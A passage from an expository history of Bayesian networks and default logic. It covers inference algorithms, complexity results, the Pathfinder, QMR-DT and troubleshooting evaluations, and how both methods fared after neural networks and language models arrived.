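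Confirming one cause lowers the probability of the other if the entry for "both" times the entry for "neither" is less than the product of the two entries for one cause alone, and raises it if the first product is greater. For the ordinary lawn, 0.99 × 0 is less than 0.9 × 0.9, so rain becomes less likely. For the well-drained lawn, 0.9 × 0.1 is more than 0.1 × 0.1, so rain becomes more likely. In a 1986 paper, Pearl called the first pattern a nonmonotonic interaction among causes. The program greatly lowers the probability of rain when it gets a new fact, without any rule about exceptions.

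### Passing messages through a tree

A network specified by 240 numbers can still define a distribution with more than a billion entries. If a program had to add up those entries to answer a question, the graph would spare the expert from specifying them all but would not make the computation practical.

Pearl's solution was to let each node do a small calculation and pass the result to its neighbours. He worried about circular reasoning. Belief in a fire raises the expectation of smoke, and smoke is evidence of fire, so if two nodes passed their current beliefs to each other, both beliefs could rise without any new evidence.

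To prevent this, each node keeps the support it gets from its causes separate from the support it gets from its effects. When it passes support to a neighbour, it leaves out the part that came from that neighbour. Pearl later proposed labelling default rules to stop a program from treating an expectation as evidence, which was a rough version of the same method.

His paper illustrates the method with a murder trial. One of three suspects is the killer, and the network is a chain:

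killer → last person to hold the weapon → laboratory report

The testimony so far gives the suspects probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 of being the killer. The killer was also the last to hold the weapon with probability 0.8, and each of the other two suspects was with probability 0.1. Passing the first list down the chain predicts who held the weapon last. For the first suspect, the probability is

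0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.66

and for the others it is 0.17 each.

The laboratory now reports on the fingerprints. Its findings fit the three suspects in the proportions 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so they favour the first only slightly. Multiplying these by the predictions and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1 gives 0.74, 0.14 and 0.12 for the last holder. The middle node also passes a message up to the killer node. For the first suspect, it is

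0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75

and for the other two it is 0.61 and 0.54. These numbers measure how well the report fits each suspect being the killer. They don't include the testimony, because the killer node already has it. Multiplying them by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and rescaling gives 0.84, 0.085 and 0.076.

Then the first suspect produces a strong alibi, which is ten times as probable if he is innocent as if he is guilty. The right calculation multiplies his original probability of 0.8 by 0.1 for the alibi and by 0.75 for the fingerprints. For the other suspects, it multiplies the original probabilities by the fingerprint factors only. The first suspect's probability drops to 0.34, just behind the second's 0.35. Pearl's paper prints 0.40 for the first suspect because its calculation starts from 0.84, which already includes the fingerprints, and so counts them twice. This mistake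 is easy to make by hand, and the paper itself warns against it.

In a tree, each new piece of evidence travels outwards once and stops at the outermost nodes. If all the nodes work at the same time, the number of steps is proportional to the length of the longest path. In a tree of 1,023 nodes where every node above the bottom row has two children, that path has only 18 links.

The first version required every node except the top one to have exactly one parent, so it could not handle an alarm with two possible causes. Kim and Pearl, in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (1983), allowed a node to have several parents. Their method works on any polytree, a network with at most one path between any two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Holmes's network and the sprinkler network are both polytrees.

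### Networks with loops

Message passing fails if there are two routes between the same nodes. Suppose a news agency issues a story with probability 0.5, a radio station and a newspaper each repeat every story from the agency, and an editor runs an item exactly when both have carried the story. The radio station and the newspaper always agree, so the probability that the editor runs the item is 0.5. But the editor's node receives a separate message of 0.5 from each and multiplies the two to get 0.25, because nothing in the messages indicates that the two sources share an origin. With evidence in the network, messages can also circulate around the loop forever, and Pearl warned that they would not settle on the correct probabilities.

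Pearl described several ways around this. One is to fix a variable that breaks the loop, solve the network once for each of its values, and average the answers, weighted by the probability of each value. In the example, the program would assume first that the agency issued the story and then that it did not. This works well when one or two variables are enough, but a large network may require fixing many, and ten yes-or-no variables already require 1,024 runs. Another is to repeatedly draw random values for the variables, given the current values of their neighbours. He noted that this usually takes a very long time to settle.

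A third option is to merge variables until no loop remains. Pearl thought it practical only for small loops. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter, in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* (1988), made it systematic. They were statisticians working on a program for electromyography, the diagnosis of nerve and muscle disorders from electrical signals, and their network had many loops. Their method turns any Bayesian network into a tree of overlapping groups of variables:

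1. Draw a line between any two parents that share a child, and then remove the arrowheads.
2. Add lines until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it.
3. Find the cliques, which are the largest groups in which every variable has a line to every other.
4. Join the cliques into a tree, so that if two cliques share a variable, every clique between them contains it too.
5. Pass messages between neighbouring cliques, using a table over the variables that they share.

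Suppose the season affects both the chance of rain and the use of the sprinkler. Arrows run from the season to rain and the sprinkler, and from both of those to wet grass, forming a loop. The first step joins rain and the sprinkler, which already puts a shortcut across the loop. One clique then contains the season, rain and the sprinkler, and the other contains rain, the sprinkler and wet grass. The message between them has an entry for each of the four combinations of rain and sprinkler, so it preserves the dependence between the two, which separate messages about rain and the sprinkler would have lost.

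The answers are exact, but the time and memory required grow exponentially with the size of the largest clique, because a clique of k yes-or-no variables needs a table with 2^k entries. Ten variables need 1,024 entries, and thirty need about a billion.

A network may need few numbers and still have a large clique. Suppose 900 yes-or-no variables form a 30-by-30 grid, with arrows into each variable from its neighbours above and to the left. No variable has more than two parents, so the tables contain at most 3,600 numbers. But however you add the lines, some clique will contain at least 31 variables, and its table will have more than two billion entries.

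Statisticians received the work warmly. In the *Discussion of the Paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter* (1988), the proposer of the vote of thanks called it "an important and positive step" towards expert systems that could genuinely deal with probability.

### Where the numbers come from

McCarthy and Hayes had objected that nobody has the necessary probabilities. Pearl answered in part that people know the graph better than the numbers. Someone who hesitates to estimate a conditional probability can often say at once whether two things are related, and whether a third explains the relation. The graph preserves those judgements even if the probabilities are estimated carelessly. In *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (1993), Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues also separated qualitative from quantitative knowledge, and illustrated the distinction with a real medical problem.

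Pearl also thought that people estimate probabilities more reliably from cause to effect. How well a fingerprint matches a laboratory reading depends only on the finger and the laboratory. The probability that a print with that reading belongs to a given suspect also depends on how common such prints are, so it would change from one town to the next. MYCIN's rules ran from evidence to hypothesis, so doctors had to supply the less stable kind of number.

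A variable with many parents still causes trouble, because its table doubles in size with every yes-or-no parent. Ten possible causes of a fever require 1,024 numbers, and no doctor has seen patients with every combination. Pearl's remedy was the noisy-OR, a rule for filling the table from one number per cause. It assumes that each cause i, acting alone, produces the effect with probability pᵢ, and that whether one cause succeeds is independent of whether the others do. The effect is then absent only if every cause that is present fails:

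P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

where the product covers only the causes that are present. The sprinkler table has this form. Rain and the sprinkler each wet the grass with probability 0.9, so together they do so with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Ten causes need ten numbers instead of 1,024.

Henrion added a number for causes that the network leaves out. In his apple network, late pruning, late fertilizing or a warm autumn could make a tree grow late in the season. The expert had estimated all eight combinations directly. With none of the three causes the probability was 0.1, with a warm autumn alone it was 0.6, and with late pruning alone it was 0.8. Treating the 0.1 as the work of unlisted causes that are always present, the formula for a warm autumn and late pruning together becomes

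1 − 0.9 × (0.4 / 0.9) × (0.2 / 0.9) = 0.91

The expert's own figure was 0.9. Four numbers would have reproduced his eight estimates almost exactly. In a larger case, a version of the noisy-OR for variables with several levels replaced 54 numbers with 10 and again came close to the expert's direct estimates.

A noisy-OR assumes that causes act independently, and this can be false. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* objects that causes seldom act independently in the networks its method is meant for. Two drugs that are harmless alone but dangerous together would violate the assumption, and so would the well-drained lawn. *Efficient Search-Based Inference for Noisy-OR Belief Networks* points out that a noisy-OR builds the pattern behind explaining away into every pair of causes. An expert who chooses a noisy-OR only to save time therefore also assumes that confirming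 one cause will never make another more likely.

Some, but not all, of the remaining numbers can be rough. The apple expert first described most probabilities in words such as "unlikely" or "a toss-up", then picked a value from a list of thirteen. Henrion showed that in reasoning from cause to effect, an error in the probability of the cause never grows, and it shrinks with each uncertain link.

Reasoning from effect to cause is more sensitive to errors in the probabilities. In one case, weather records put the probability of cold stress in the region at 0.95, but nobody had reported any. The expert had estimated the probability of no reports, given cold stress, at 0.025, which lowered the probability of cold stress to 0.33. If he had said 0.1, it would have been 0.67. An expert could easily make an error of that size, and here it would reverse the conclusion, because the two pieces of evidence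 conflict and the answer depends on their exact strengths.

The network also revealed an error by the expert, who had substantially overestimated the value of treating some typical orchards with a fungicide. After going through the network's calculation in detail, he decided that it was right.

### Hard in the worst case

Gregory Cooper, who had earlier helped test how much MYCIN's certainty factors mattered, proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (1990) that exact inference is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. No exact method can therefore avoid the large tables in every network, unless the many problems in NP that seem hard are in fact easy.

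The proof, which Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* retraces, turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether any choice of true and false for the letters satisfies all of them. In the network, each letter is a node that is true or false with equal probability. Each condition is a node whose parents are its three letters, and it is true exactly when the condition holds. A chain of further nodes combines the conditions one at a time, so that the last node is true exactly when all of them hold. The probability that the last node is true is therefore the share of choices that solve the puzzle. This probability is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast program for exact inference would also solve every such puzzle quickly. No node has more than three parents, so exact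 inference remains hard even when the probability tables are small.

An approximate answer would often be enough, but its accuracy is hard to guarantee too. Before any evidence is observed, a program can easily estimate an event's probability by repeatedly drawing a value for each variable from its table, parents first, and counting how often the event occurs. Ten thousand such samples give an estimate within about 0.01 of the true probability at least 95 percent of the time, no matter how large the network is. With evidence, the program has to discard every sample that doesn't match it. If the evidence had a probability of one in a billion, the program would need about a billion samples to keep one.

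Dagum and Luby proved in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (1993) that approximation does not remove this difficulty in general. According to *Probabilistic Inference*, part of an online textbook at artint.info, once there is evidence, even guaranteeing an error of less than 0.5 is NP-hard. A program that always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, so guaranteeing any improvement on it is NP-hard.

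The puzzle shows why. Suppose we can estimate, with an error below 0.5, the probability that the first letter is true given that all the conditions hold. If the estimate is above 0.5, the actual probability is above 0, so some solution makes the letter true. Otherwise the actual probability is below 1, so some solution makes it false. We can fix the letter at that value and repeat with the next one until we have a complete solution.

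Bayesian networks therefore had no advantage over default logic in the worst case. Exact inference amounts to counting the solutions of such a puzzle, and Seinosuke Toda proved that a fast method for counting them would also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy fast, including the questions about extensions that make default logic hard. Charniak (1991) wrote that Bayesian networks were to many researchers on uncertainty what resolution theorem proving was to the logicians in AI. Logicians used resolution, a standard method for automatic proof, even though it also takes exponential time on some problems.

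These results concern arbitrary networks with arbitrary evidence. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that inference takes much less than exponential time in some classes of network. Two such classes are polytrees whose nodes have few parents and networks with small cliques. A user can also find out in advance how much computation the clique-tree method will need. The program can build the tree before any evidence arrives, and the largest clique then determines the size of the largest table. In the garden example with seasons, that table has eight entries if the season is either wet or dry.

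## Why the field moved, and what became of both methods, 1988–2026

By 1988 Bayesian networks had a theory and exact algorithms, but most published examples were small. Their supporters still had to show that an expert could fill in a network for a large problem, and that the network would give better answers than existing programs.

### Pathfinder

The most closely studied case is Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists identify diseases from slides of lymph-node tissue. Heckerman and others at Stanford began it in 1983 with Bharat Nathwani, a pathologist at the University of Southern California. The program covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features. To show how hard these diagnoses are, Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, cite a study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases in which specialists had to change as many as 65 percent of the general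 pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases.

Before turning to probability, the group built a version that used logical rules without numbers. It ignored uncertainty, and because it worked through its rules in a fixed order, it asked irrelevant questions that annoyed Nathwani. The group considered fuzzy logic next, but found that one expert called a type of cell "rare" when a section contained one to five of them, while another allowed up to ten. Getting the experts to agree on definitions was easier than using fuzzy logic.

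The next version used a special case of Dempster–Shafer theory, which combines measures of how strongly each piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. Nathwani was satisfied with it, but his colleagues switched the program to Bayes' rule without telling him. The new version assumed that all features are independent given the disease. After a few cases, Nathwani asked what they had done to the program and said it was fantastic.

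Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, a 1988 workshop paper, repeated this informal trial on 24 difficult cases. A trainee pathologist entered the features, and all three methods used the same probabilities, which Nathwani had supplied. Nathwani then rated from 0 to 10 how well each method's conclusions matched his own beliefs.

| Method | Average rating | Cases with the preferred diagnosis (of 24) | Average loss (micromorts) |
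|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, features independent given each disease | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| MYCIN-like, features also independent given the absence of each disease | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
| Based on Dempster–Shafer theory | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. The loss measures how much worse off a patient would be with the program's diagnosis than with the best diagnosis available from the same features. The third method's loss is equivalent to an extra 1 percent risk of dying. Heckerman suspected that the method's main fault was its handling of negative evidence, since a finding that ruled out a disease left that disease's score unchanged.

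The gap between the first two methods comes from the extra independence assumption. Suppose a patient has exactly one of three equally likely diseases, and twenty findings that are independent given the disease. Each finding has probability 0.8 under disease A, 0.6 under B and 0.2 under C. Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio 0.8/0.6 twenty times and gives A a probability of 99.7 percent. The MYCIN-like method compares B's 0.6 with the average for its rivals, 0.5, so it also counts every finding in favour of B. The scores of A and B both approach 1, so A ends up with only 51 percent after rescaling.

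In five of the 24 cases, though, Nathwani preferred the MYCIN-like method. Some features in those cases were not independent, so both methods counted evidence twice. This made the results from Bayes' rule overconfident, but the MYCIN-like method partly cancelled the error because it tended to flatten differences.

At each of the first three workshops on uncertainty in AI, at least one researcher had argued that the choice of inference method makes little difference in a large, real system. The Dempster–Shafer result refutes that as a general claim. But the other two methods led to equally good diagnoses, which supports the claim for the choice between those two.

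### Adding the missing arrows

All three methods assumed that the features were independent. Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, tested whether it was worth dropping that assumption. Pathfinder 1 treated all features as independent given the disease. Pathfinder 2 used a Bayesian network with arrows between dependent features.

Nathwani drew small networks, each for telling a few similar diseases apart, and an algorithm combined them into the large one. This took 35 hours. The finished network contained 74,854 probabilities, but he had to supply only 13,736 of them, fewer than the 16,620 that Pathfinder 1 had needed, because he could group diseases that gave a feature the same probabilities. McCarthy and Hayes had objected in 1969 that such numbers are not ordinarily available, but Nathwani supplied his in 39 hours, or about one every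 ten seconds.

For the test, a community pathologist entered features from 53 cases that other hospitals had referred to Nathwani. He rated the two programs' conclusions without knowing which was which. Pathfinder 1 averaged 7.99 and Pathfinder 2 averaged 8.94, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007).

The reasons for the improvement only partly support the theory. Pathfinder 2 scored at least 1.5 points higher in twelve cases, but the pathologist had entered features that depended on each other in only three of them. In five others, the arrows helped because they had let Nathwani answer easier questions. For Pathfinder 1, he had estimated how often large cells in each disease have a certain colour. For Pathfinder 2, he first estimated which types of large cell occur in the disease, and then the colour of each type, so he no longer had to average over the types in his head.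 Some of the remaining gains came from what he had learned about one feature since building the first version, rather than from the arrows.

The average loss fell from 340 micromorts to 16. At the $20 per micromort that Nathwani said he would pay, the reduction was worth about $6,000 per patient, and Heckerman and Nathwani calculated that the roughly 40 extra hours of work would pay for themselves after three cases. That estimate is shaky because it depends on only a few errors. Pathfinder 1 missed the preferred diagnosis in six cases and Pathfinder 2 in three, and the published averages and standard deviations imply that a single case caused nearly half of Pathfinder 1's total loss, or more.

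Nathwani also supplied the program's knowledge, judged its answers and was a co-author. The answers were judged against his own opinion of the listed features, so the trial could not have shown that the program was better than he was. The group did not use the patient's actual disease as the standard because, when they did so in a separate study, non-specialists' mistakes in recognising features completely hid the difference between the two versions. For a pathologist in a community hospital, learning to recognise the features correctly may have mattered more than any of the arrows in the network.

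Still, the American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling a version of Pathfinder called Intellipath in 1988, and about 200 pathologists were using it by 1992.

### QMR-DT

A lymph node rarely has two diseases at once, so Pathfinder could treat the diseases as alternatives. But a patient in general medicine may well have several. Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a program from the University of Pittsburgh, handled such patients with a scoring scheme that had no basis in probability. Its knowledge base took more than 20 person-years to build. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (1991), Shwe, Middleton and colleagues converted an earlier version of that knowledge base into a Bayesian network, QMR-DT, where DT stands for "decision-theoretic".

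The QMR-DT network has 534 diseases in one layer, 4,040 findings in another and 40,740 arrows from diseases to findings. An average finding has about ten possible causes, too many to specify a probability for every combination of them. QMR-DT therefore used the noisy-OR, which needs one number for each arrow and one for the chance that each finding appears without any listed disease. Adding one number for each disease's frequency brings the total to 45,314, not counting adjustments for age and sex.

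Shwe and colleagues knew that the network wrongly left out some arrows. It treated all diseases as independent, although narrowing of the aortic valve greatly raises the risk of heart failure. It also had no node for blood calcium, which causes both muscle weakness and constipation when an overactive parathyroid gland raises it. The two symptoms therefore remain dependent even when the disease is known. The group listed these errors and planned to correct those that turned out to affect diagnosis.

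The disease frequencies came from hospital records. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* puts the number of discharges at about 192,000. All 3,000 patients recorded with a certain adrenal disorder were women, so the program inferred that men never have it. When one of the test cases was a man with the disorder, the program gave the correct diagnosis a probability of zero, which no symptom could raise under Bayes' rule. The group entered a figure of 1,000 men and reran the case.

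In the second part of the paper, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues compared QMR-DT with QMR on 23 cases from a medical education series, each with a single correct disease. They also ran a simpler program that used QMR-DT's probabilities but assumed every patient had exactly one disease.

| Program | Correct disease ranked first | In the top five | In the top twenty | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
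| QMR | 11 | 21 | 22 | 5 to 20 seconds |
| QMR-DT | 12 | 18 | 20 | 94 minutes |
| One-disease version | 13 | 20 | 23 | 3 seconds |

None of the differences in ranking was statistically significant. QMR ran on a different computer from the other two, but that does not explain a gap this large. QMR-DT was slow because it estimated its answers from 40,000 random samples per case. On harder cases with several diseases, two runs of the same program often disagreed, although a later change to the sampling method made the results repeatable.

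*A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, which describes an exact method for the same network, had suggested that QMR-DT might significantly outperform QMR, but it did not in this trial. Each case involved a single disease, so QMR-DT could not benefit from allowing several. Middleton and colleagues claimed only that they had turned a large heuristic system into a probabilistic one of comparable accuracy. They could now also test the system's assumptions one at a time. Giving every disease the same frequency made no significant difference, but giving every finding the same small chance of appearing without a listed disease did, cutting the number of correct diseases in the top five from 18 to 14.

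### Which part to check first

Companies had a use for the same methods outside medicine. In *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty*, Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1994) describe a Microsoft program that works out how to repair a faulty device at the lowest expected cost. They applied it to printing problems, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines.

Suppose exactly one of two parts is broken. Part 1 is to blame with probability p₁ and costs C₁ to repair, and part 2 has probability p₂ and cost C₂. Repairing part 1 first has an expected cost of

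C₁ + (1 − p₁) × C₂

because you pay for the second repair only if the first one fails. Comparing this with the opposite order shows that part 1 should come first whenever

p₁ / C₁ > p₂ / C₂

If a loose cable causes 30 percent of printing failures and takes one minute to fix, and a bad driver causes the other 70 percent and takes ten minutes, starting with the cable is faster on average, even though the driver is the more likely cause. The expected time is 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 minutes, compared with 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 10.3 minutes if you start with the driver.

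The same rule works for any number of parts, as long as only one is broken and the costs don't affect each other. Real repairs also involve tests, and a plan covering every order of tests and repairs quickly grows too, reaching nearly 340,000 endings with five parts and three possible tests. The program therefore considers one test at a time, as if no other test would follow. It uses the Bayesian network to update the probabilities after each step, and calls a technician when that has the lowest expected cost. In an example from *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, the program doesn't ask where the printer is located, because asking first has an expected cost of 13.71 minutes, compared with 13.62 for starting repairs at once.

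Default logic can give each possible fault its own extension, but it cannot represent that one fault is more probable than another or cheaper to check.

### Learning the graph from data

Building Pathfinder took weeks of an expert's time. In the early 1990s, researchers found ways to get both the arrows and the numbers from records. In *A Bayesian Method for the Induction of Probabilistic Networks from Data*, Cooper and Herskovits (1992) judged each possible graph by how probable the recorded cases would be under it, averaging over all the values its tables could take.

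For a yes-or-no variable, this average has a simple form. If all values of an unknown probability are equally plausible beforehand, the probability of a particular sequence with s yeses and f noes is

s! × f! / (s + f + 1)!

Suppose you recorded wet grass on five of six rainy days and one of six dry days. Without an arrow from rain to wet grass, the method treats all twelve days as one sequence of six yeses and six noes, and the formula gives a probability of 1/12,012. With the arrow, rainy and dry days each have their own unknown probability of wet grass. The formula gives 1/42 for each group, and 1/42 × 1/42 = 1/1,764 for both. The records are 6.8 times as probable with the arrow, so the method favours adding it.

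If the grass had been wet on three rainy days and three dry ones, the figure with the arrow would be 1/140 × 1/140 = 1/19,600. This is lower than the 1/12,012 without the arrow, so the method would leave it out. An unnecessary arrow spreads the probability over patterns that did not occur, so the method needs no separate penalty for complicated graphs.

There are far too many graphs to score them all. Cooper and Herskovits's algorithm, K2, requires the user to put the variables in order, like Pearl's procedure for building a graph by hand. For each variable, it adds as a parent whichever earlier variable most improves the score, and stops when no addition helps. Cooper and Herskovits tested K2 on 10,000 artificial cases drawn from ALARM, a network for monitoring patients under anaesthesia that has 37 variables and 46 arrows. K2 recovered all but one of the arrows and added one that did not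 belong.

That is impressive, but the test was easy. The data came from a Bayesian network, so a correct graph existed, and K2 was given an ordering of the variables that was consistent with it. In *Learning Bayesian Networks*, Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering combined prior knowledge with data by starting from a network that encoded a user's beliefs and revising it with 10,000 cases.

### The argument inside the field

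While these programs were being built, researchers were still arguing about first principles. Drew McDermott, who had helped to found nonmonotonic logic, published *A Critique of Pure Reason* in *Computational Intelligence* in 1987. Many logicians in AI hoped to write down common sense as a set of axioms first and worry about programs later. McDermott had shared that hope, but now argued that it depended on the false premise that a large part of thinking is deduction. Working out the cause of a symptom, for example, is not deduction, because the conclusion can be false even when all the premises are true. Nonmonotonic logic was meant to cover such cases, but the Yale shooting problem had convinced him that it did not. He concluded that nobody could say what a program should know without also saying how it would use that knowledge. The logicians had lost an important ally, though McDermott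 was not arguing for probability.

Cheeseman's essay *An Inquiry into Computer Understanding* appeared in the same journal in 1988, followed by a set of replies. It extended his earlier defence of probability into an attack on logic as a basis for AI. The disagreement was still going several years later, when Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, who favoured a different numerical method called possibility theory, argued against Bayesian networks at a conference on knowledge representation. In *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning* (1994), they conceded that Bayesian networks were by then the most popular model of reasoning under uncertainty and had made certainty factors obsolete, but they doubted that anyone knew exactly which reasoning tasks the networks were good for.

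One of their objections was that a single probability distribution cannot express ignorance. If you know nothing about the colour of a ball, you might give "red" a probability of one half if the alternative is "not red", or one third if the alternatives are "blue" and "green". The number depends on how you list the possibilities. In logic, "red" is simply unknown. This is a weakness of probability when there is no information at all, and Dubois and Prade were right that adding probabilities about the probabilities only complicates the picture. The weakness mattered less for Pathfinder, where the expert had seen thousands of slides.

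They also complained that Bayesian networks never produce a contradiction, which Pearl had counted as an advantage. Dubois and Prade replied that contradictions help reveal an expert's mistakes, and that if the expert supplies exactly as many numbers as the method needs, no contradiction can appear. Henrion's apple grower shows that people do catch errors in a network, but by noticing that an answer looks wrong.

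A third objection, from Dubois and Prade, seems weaker. They asked how a graph without cycles could hold both "most students are young" and "few young people are students". An arrow from "student" to "young" is enough. In a town of 1,000 people, suppose 45 of the 50 students are young and 300 of the other 950 people are. Then 90 percent of students are young, and 13 percent of young people are students. But the expert must supply two numbers that neither sentence contains, so the objection about missing numbers still applies.

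Nobody really won this debate. In *Directions in uncertainty reasoning*, Neufeld (1997) recalls that a decade earlier the community had spent much of its time on the nature of uncertainty and on alternatives to probability. By the time he wrote, it had largely turned to building networks, computing with them and learning them from data.

### Five explanations

One explanation for the shift is that Bayesian networks state their independence assumptions openly. Heckerman and colleagues found that the alternatives they had tried, including certainty factors and QMR's scores, still made the independence assumptions of the old diagnostic programs and "merely obscured" them. Stating an assumption openly makes it easier to repair, as Pathfinder 2 showed, but the assumption may still be false. The version of Pathfinder that first impressed Nathwani assumed that all features were independent, and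 QMR-DT kept many assumptions that its builders knew were false, yet both worked reasonably well.

Probability also gave the field an agreed standard for a right answer. Once two people accept a network and the evidence, they must accept the same probabilities. If their programs give different probabilities, at least one program has a bug or has not finished. Researchers could therefore compare algorithms and improve them. People who worked on default logic often disagreed about the right conclusion, such as whether penguins inherit wings from birds. Yet probability theory had offered the same standard in 1970, when most AI researchers were giving up on probability. The standard also covers only the calculation, so Nathwani still had to judge whether the network itself was right.

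People could now do probability calculations that they could not do in 1970. Graphs cut the number of probabilities from billions to thousands, and message passing and clique trees made exact answers feasible for many useful networks. These advances explain the timing better than anything else on the list, but they do not explain why Bayesian networks beat default logic, since both are intractable in the worst case and both have fast special cases. In the one direct comparison of running times here, QMR finished in seconds and QMR-DT took an hour and a half.

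Learning from data came too late to start the shift. Pearl's book appeared and Intellipath went on sale in 1988, four years before Cooper and Herskovits published the K2 learning algorithm in full. But learning probably did a lot to sustain the shift. Companies and hospitals were collecting more and more records, and default logic had no comparable way to use them. A table of frequencies can show how often birds fly, but someone still has to decide whether that makes flying a default. In Neufeld's account, most papers at a 1997 meeting on uncertain reasoning were about getting models from data.

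The last explanation is that the field changed its problem. Reiter and McCarthy wanted a machine that could fill in what a description leaves out, for example by assuming there is no bridge in the missionaries puzzle, or by concluding from a timetable that an unlisted flight does not exist. Pathfinder, QMR-DT and the printer program all do diagnosis, and none of them had to fill in missing information in this way. Diagnosis suits probability unusually well because the list of possible causes is fixed in advance, the same causes recur often enough for someone to know their frequencies, and one can estimate how bad a mistake would be.

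The trials also never compared Bayesian networks with default logic. Pathfinder's builders dropped their purely logical version after evaluating it informally, and that version did not use default rules. In the formal comparisons, the methods that lost were certainty factors and a version of Dempster–Shafer theory. The record therefore supports the claim that networks worked better than the other numerical schemes and became practical just as diagnosis was drawing attention and money. It does not support the broader claim that probability beat logic, because default logic lost its central place in the field without being beaten on the problems it was designed for.

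Pearl has given a simpler account of what was new. The expert building a Bayesian network describes the disease or the oil field and leaves the program to work out what the evidence implies, whereas in a rule-based system the expert describes what to do with the evidence. This helps explain why one network can both predict symptoms and diagnose causes. The contrast with Reiter is weaker, because his default theories also described a domain and left the procedure open.

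### Default rules after the shift

Default reasoning survived mainly in a simplified form. In 1988 Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz defined the stable models of a logic program, and their definition led to answer set programming. A programmer writes rules such as

x flies if x is a bird and nothing shows that x does not fly

and a solver looks for answer sets, which are sets of simple statements that the rules support. Such a rule is one of Reiter's default rules, and an answer set corresponds to an extension. Because the rules have such a restricted form, deciding whether a basic program has an answer set is a problem at the first level of the polynomial hierarchy instead of the second. Solvers can then use the fast search techniques that engineers developed for logic puzzles.

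The restriction also removes the unwanted answer in the Yale shooting problem. In the original version, "firing a loaded gun kills" was an ordinary logical sentence, which also works backwards. A program could assume that the person stays alive and deduce that the gun became unloaded during the wait. A rule in answer set programming works only forwards, from the loaded gun to the death. Nothing then supports the claim that the gun became unloaded, so it stays loaded, and the program has a single answer set, in which the person dies. Goldszmidt and Pearl had solved their version similarly, by requiring every rule to run from cause to effect.

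In one early application, around 2000, a group at Texas Tech University wrote an answer set program to help space shuttle flight controllers manage the small jets that steered the shuttle in orbit. Two of the 44 jets could fail in 946 combinations and three in 13,244, not counting faults in the valves and switches that fed them, so nobody could write out a procedure for every case in advance. The program assumed that each part worked unless someone had reported a fault, and that a valve stayed as it was unless something moved it. It then searched for a sequence of switch settings that would still allow the planned manoeuvre. The controllers needed a plan that would work given the known faults, and a probability for each part would not have helped them much to find one.

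Default reasoning also continues in formal argumentation, which represents a dispute as a graph of arguments that attack one another. Phan Minh Dung showed in 1995 that Reiter's default logic is a special case of this framework. In the Nixon example, the argument that he is a pacifist because he is a Quaker and the argument that he is not because he is a Republican attack each other. Accepting one or the other gives the same two options as Reiter's two extensions. The framework suits law, where people want to see which objection defeated a claim.

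### Bayesian networks after neural networks

Bayesian networks stayed at the centre of AI for longer than default logic, but they lost that place too. From about 2012, neural networks trained on large collections of data overtook other methods at recognising images and speech, and later at handling text. No expert can draw the graph for these tasks. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and nobody can say which of them are independent given which others. A neural network doesn't need this information. It starts with adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes them until the outputs fit the examples.

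Most language models generate text one word or word fragment at a time, computing a probability for each possible next piece given the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, by the same chain rule that Pearl used to derive Bayesian networks. Pearl then removed every dependence that an expert judged irrelevant. A language model keeps every dependence within the stretch of text it can take in, so drawn as a Bayesian network, it would have an arrow from each word to every later one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the table for just the fourth word would need 125 trillion rows, so the model computes each row from its weights as needed.

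In a trained model, some words may well be nearly irrelevant to others, but there is no graph whose missing arrows show this. Anyone who wants to know which independences hold has to work them out from the weights or test for them.

Language models also took over much of the common-sense reasoning that default logic was created for, and that default logic and Bayesian networks had competed to handle in the 1980s. They can infer whether Tweety flies, and revise the answer when told that Tweety is a penguin, although nobody gave them a default rule or a table of birds.

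Both methods remain in use where people need to inspect the reasoning. Engineers use Bayesian networks to assess the risk of rare accidents, and forensic scientists use them to weigh evidence, since in both fields data are scarce and someone may have to defend each number. Pearl and others also developed the graphs into a method for estimating the effects of actions, which is now common in epidemiology. Researchers have connected both methods to language models. The language model drafts either an answer set program or a graph with its probabilities from a description in ordinary English, and an older, exact algorithm computes the answer. This saves much of the labour of writing rules or questioning experts. However, if the model leaves out an exception or an arrow, the algorithm will compute its answer from an incorrect program or graph.

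## Heuristic arguments, from the 2022 proposal to the estimators of 2026

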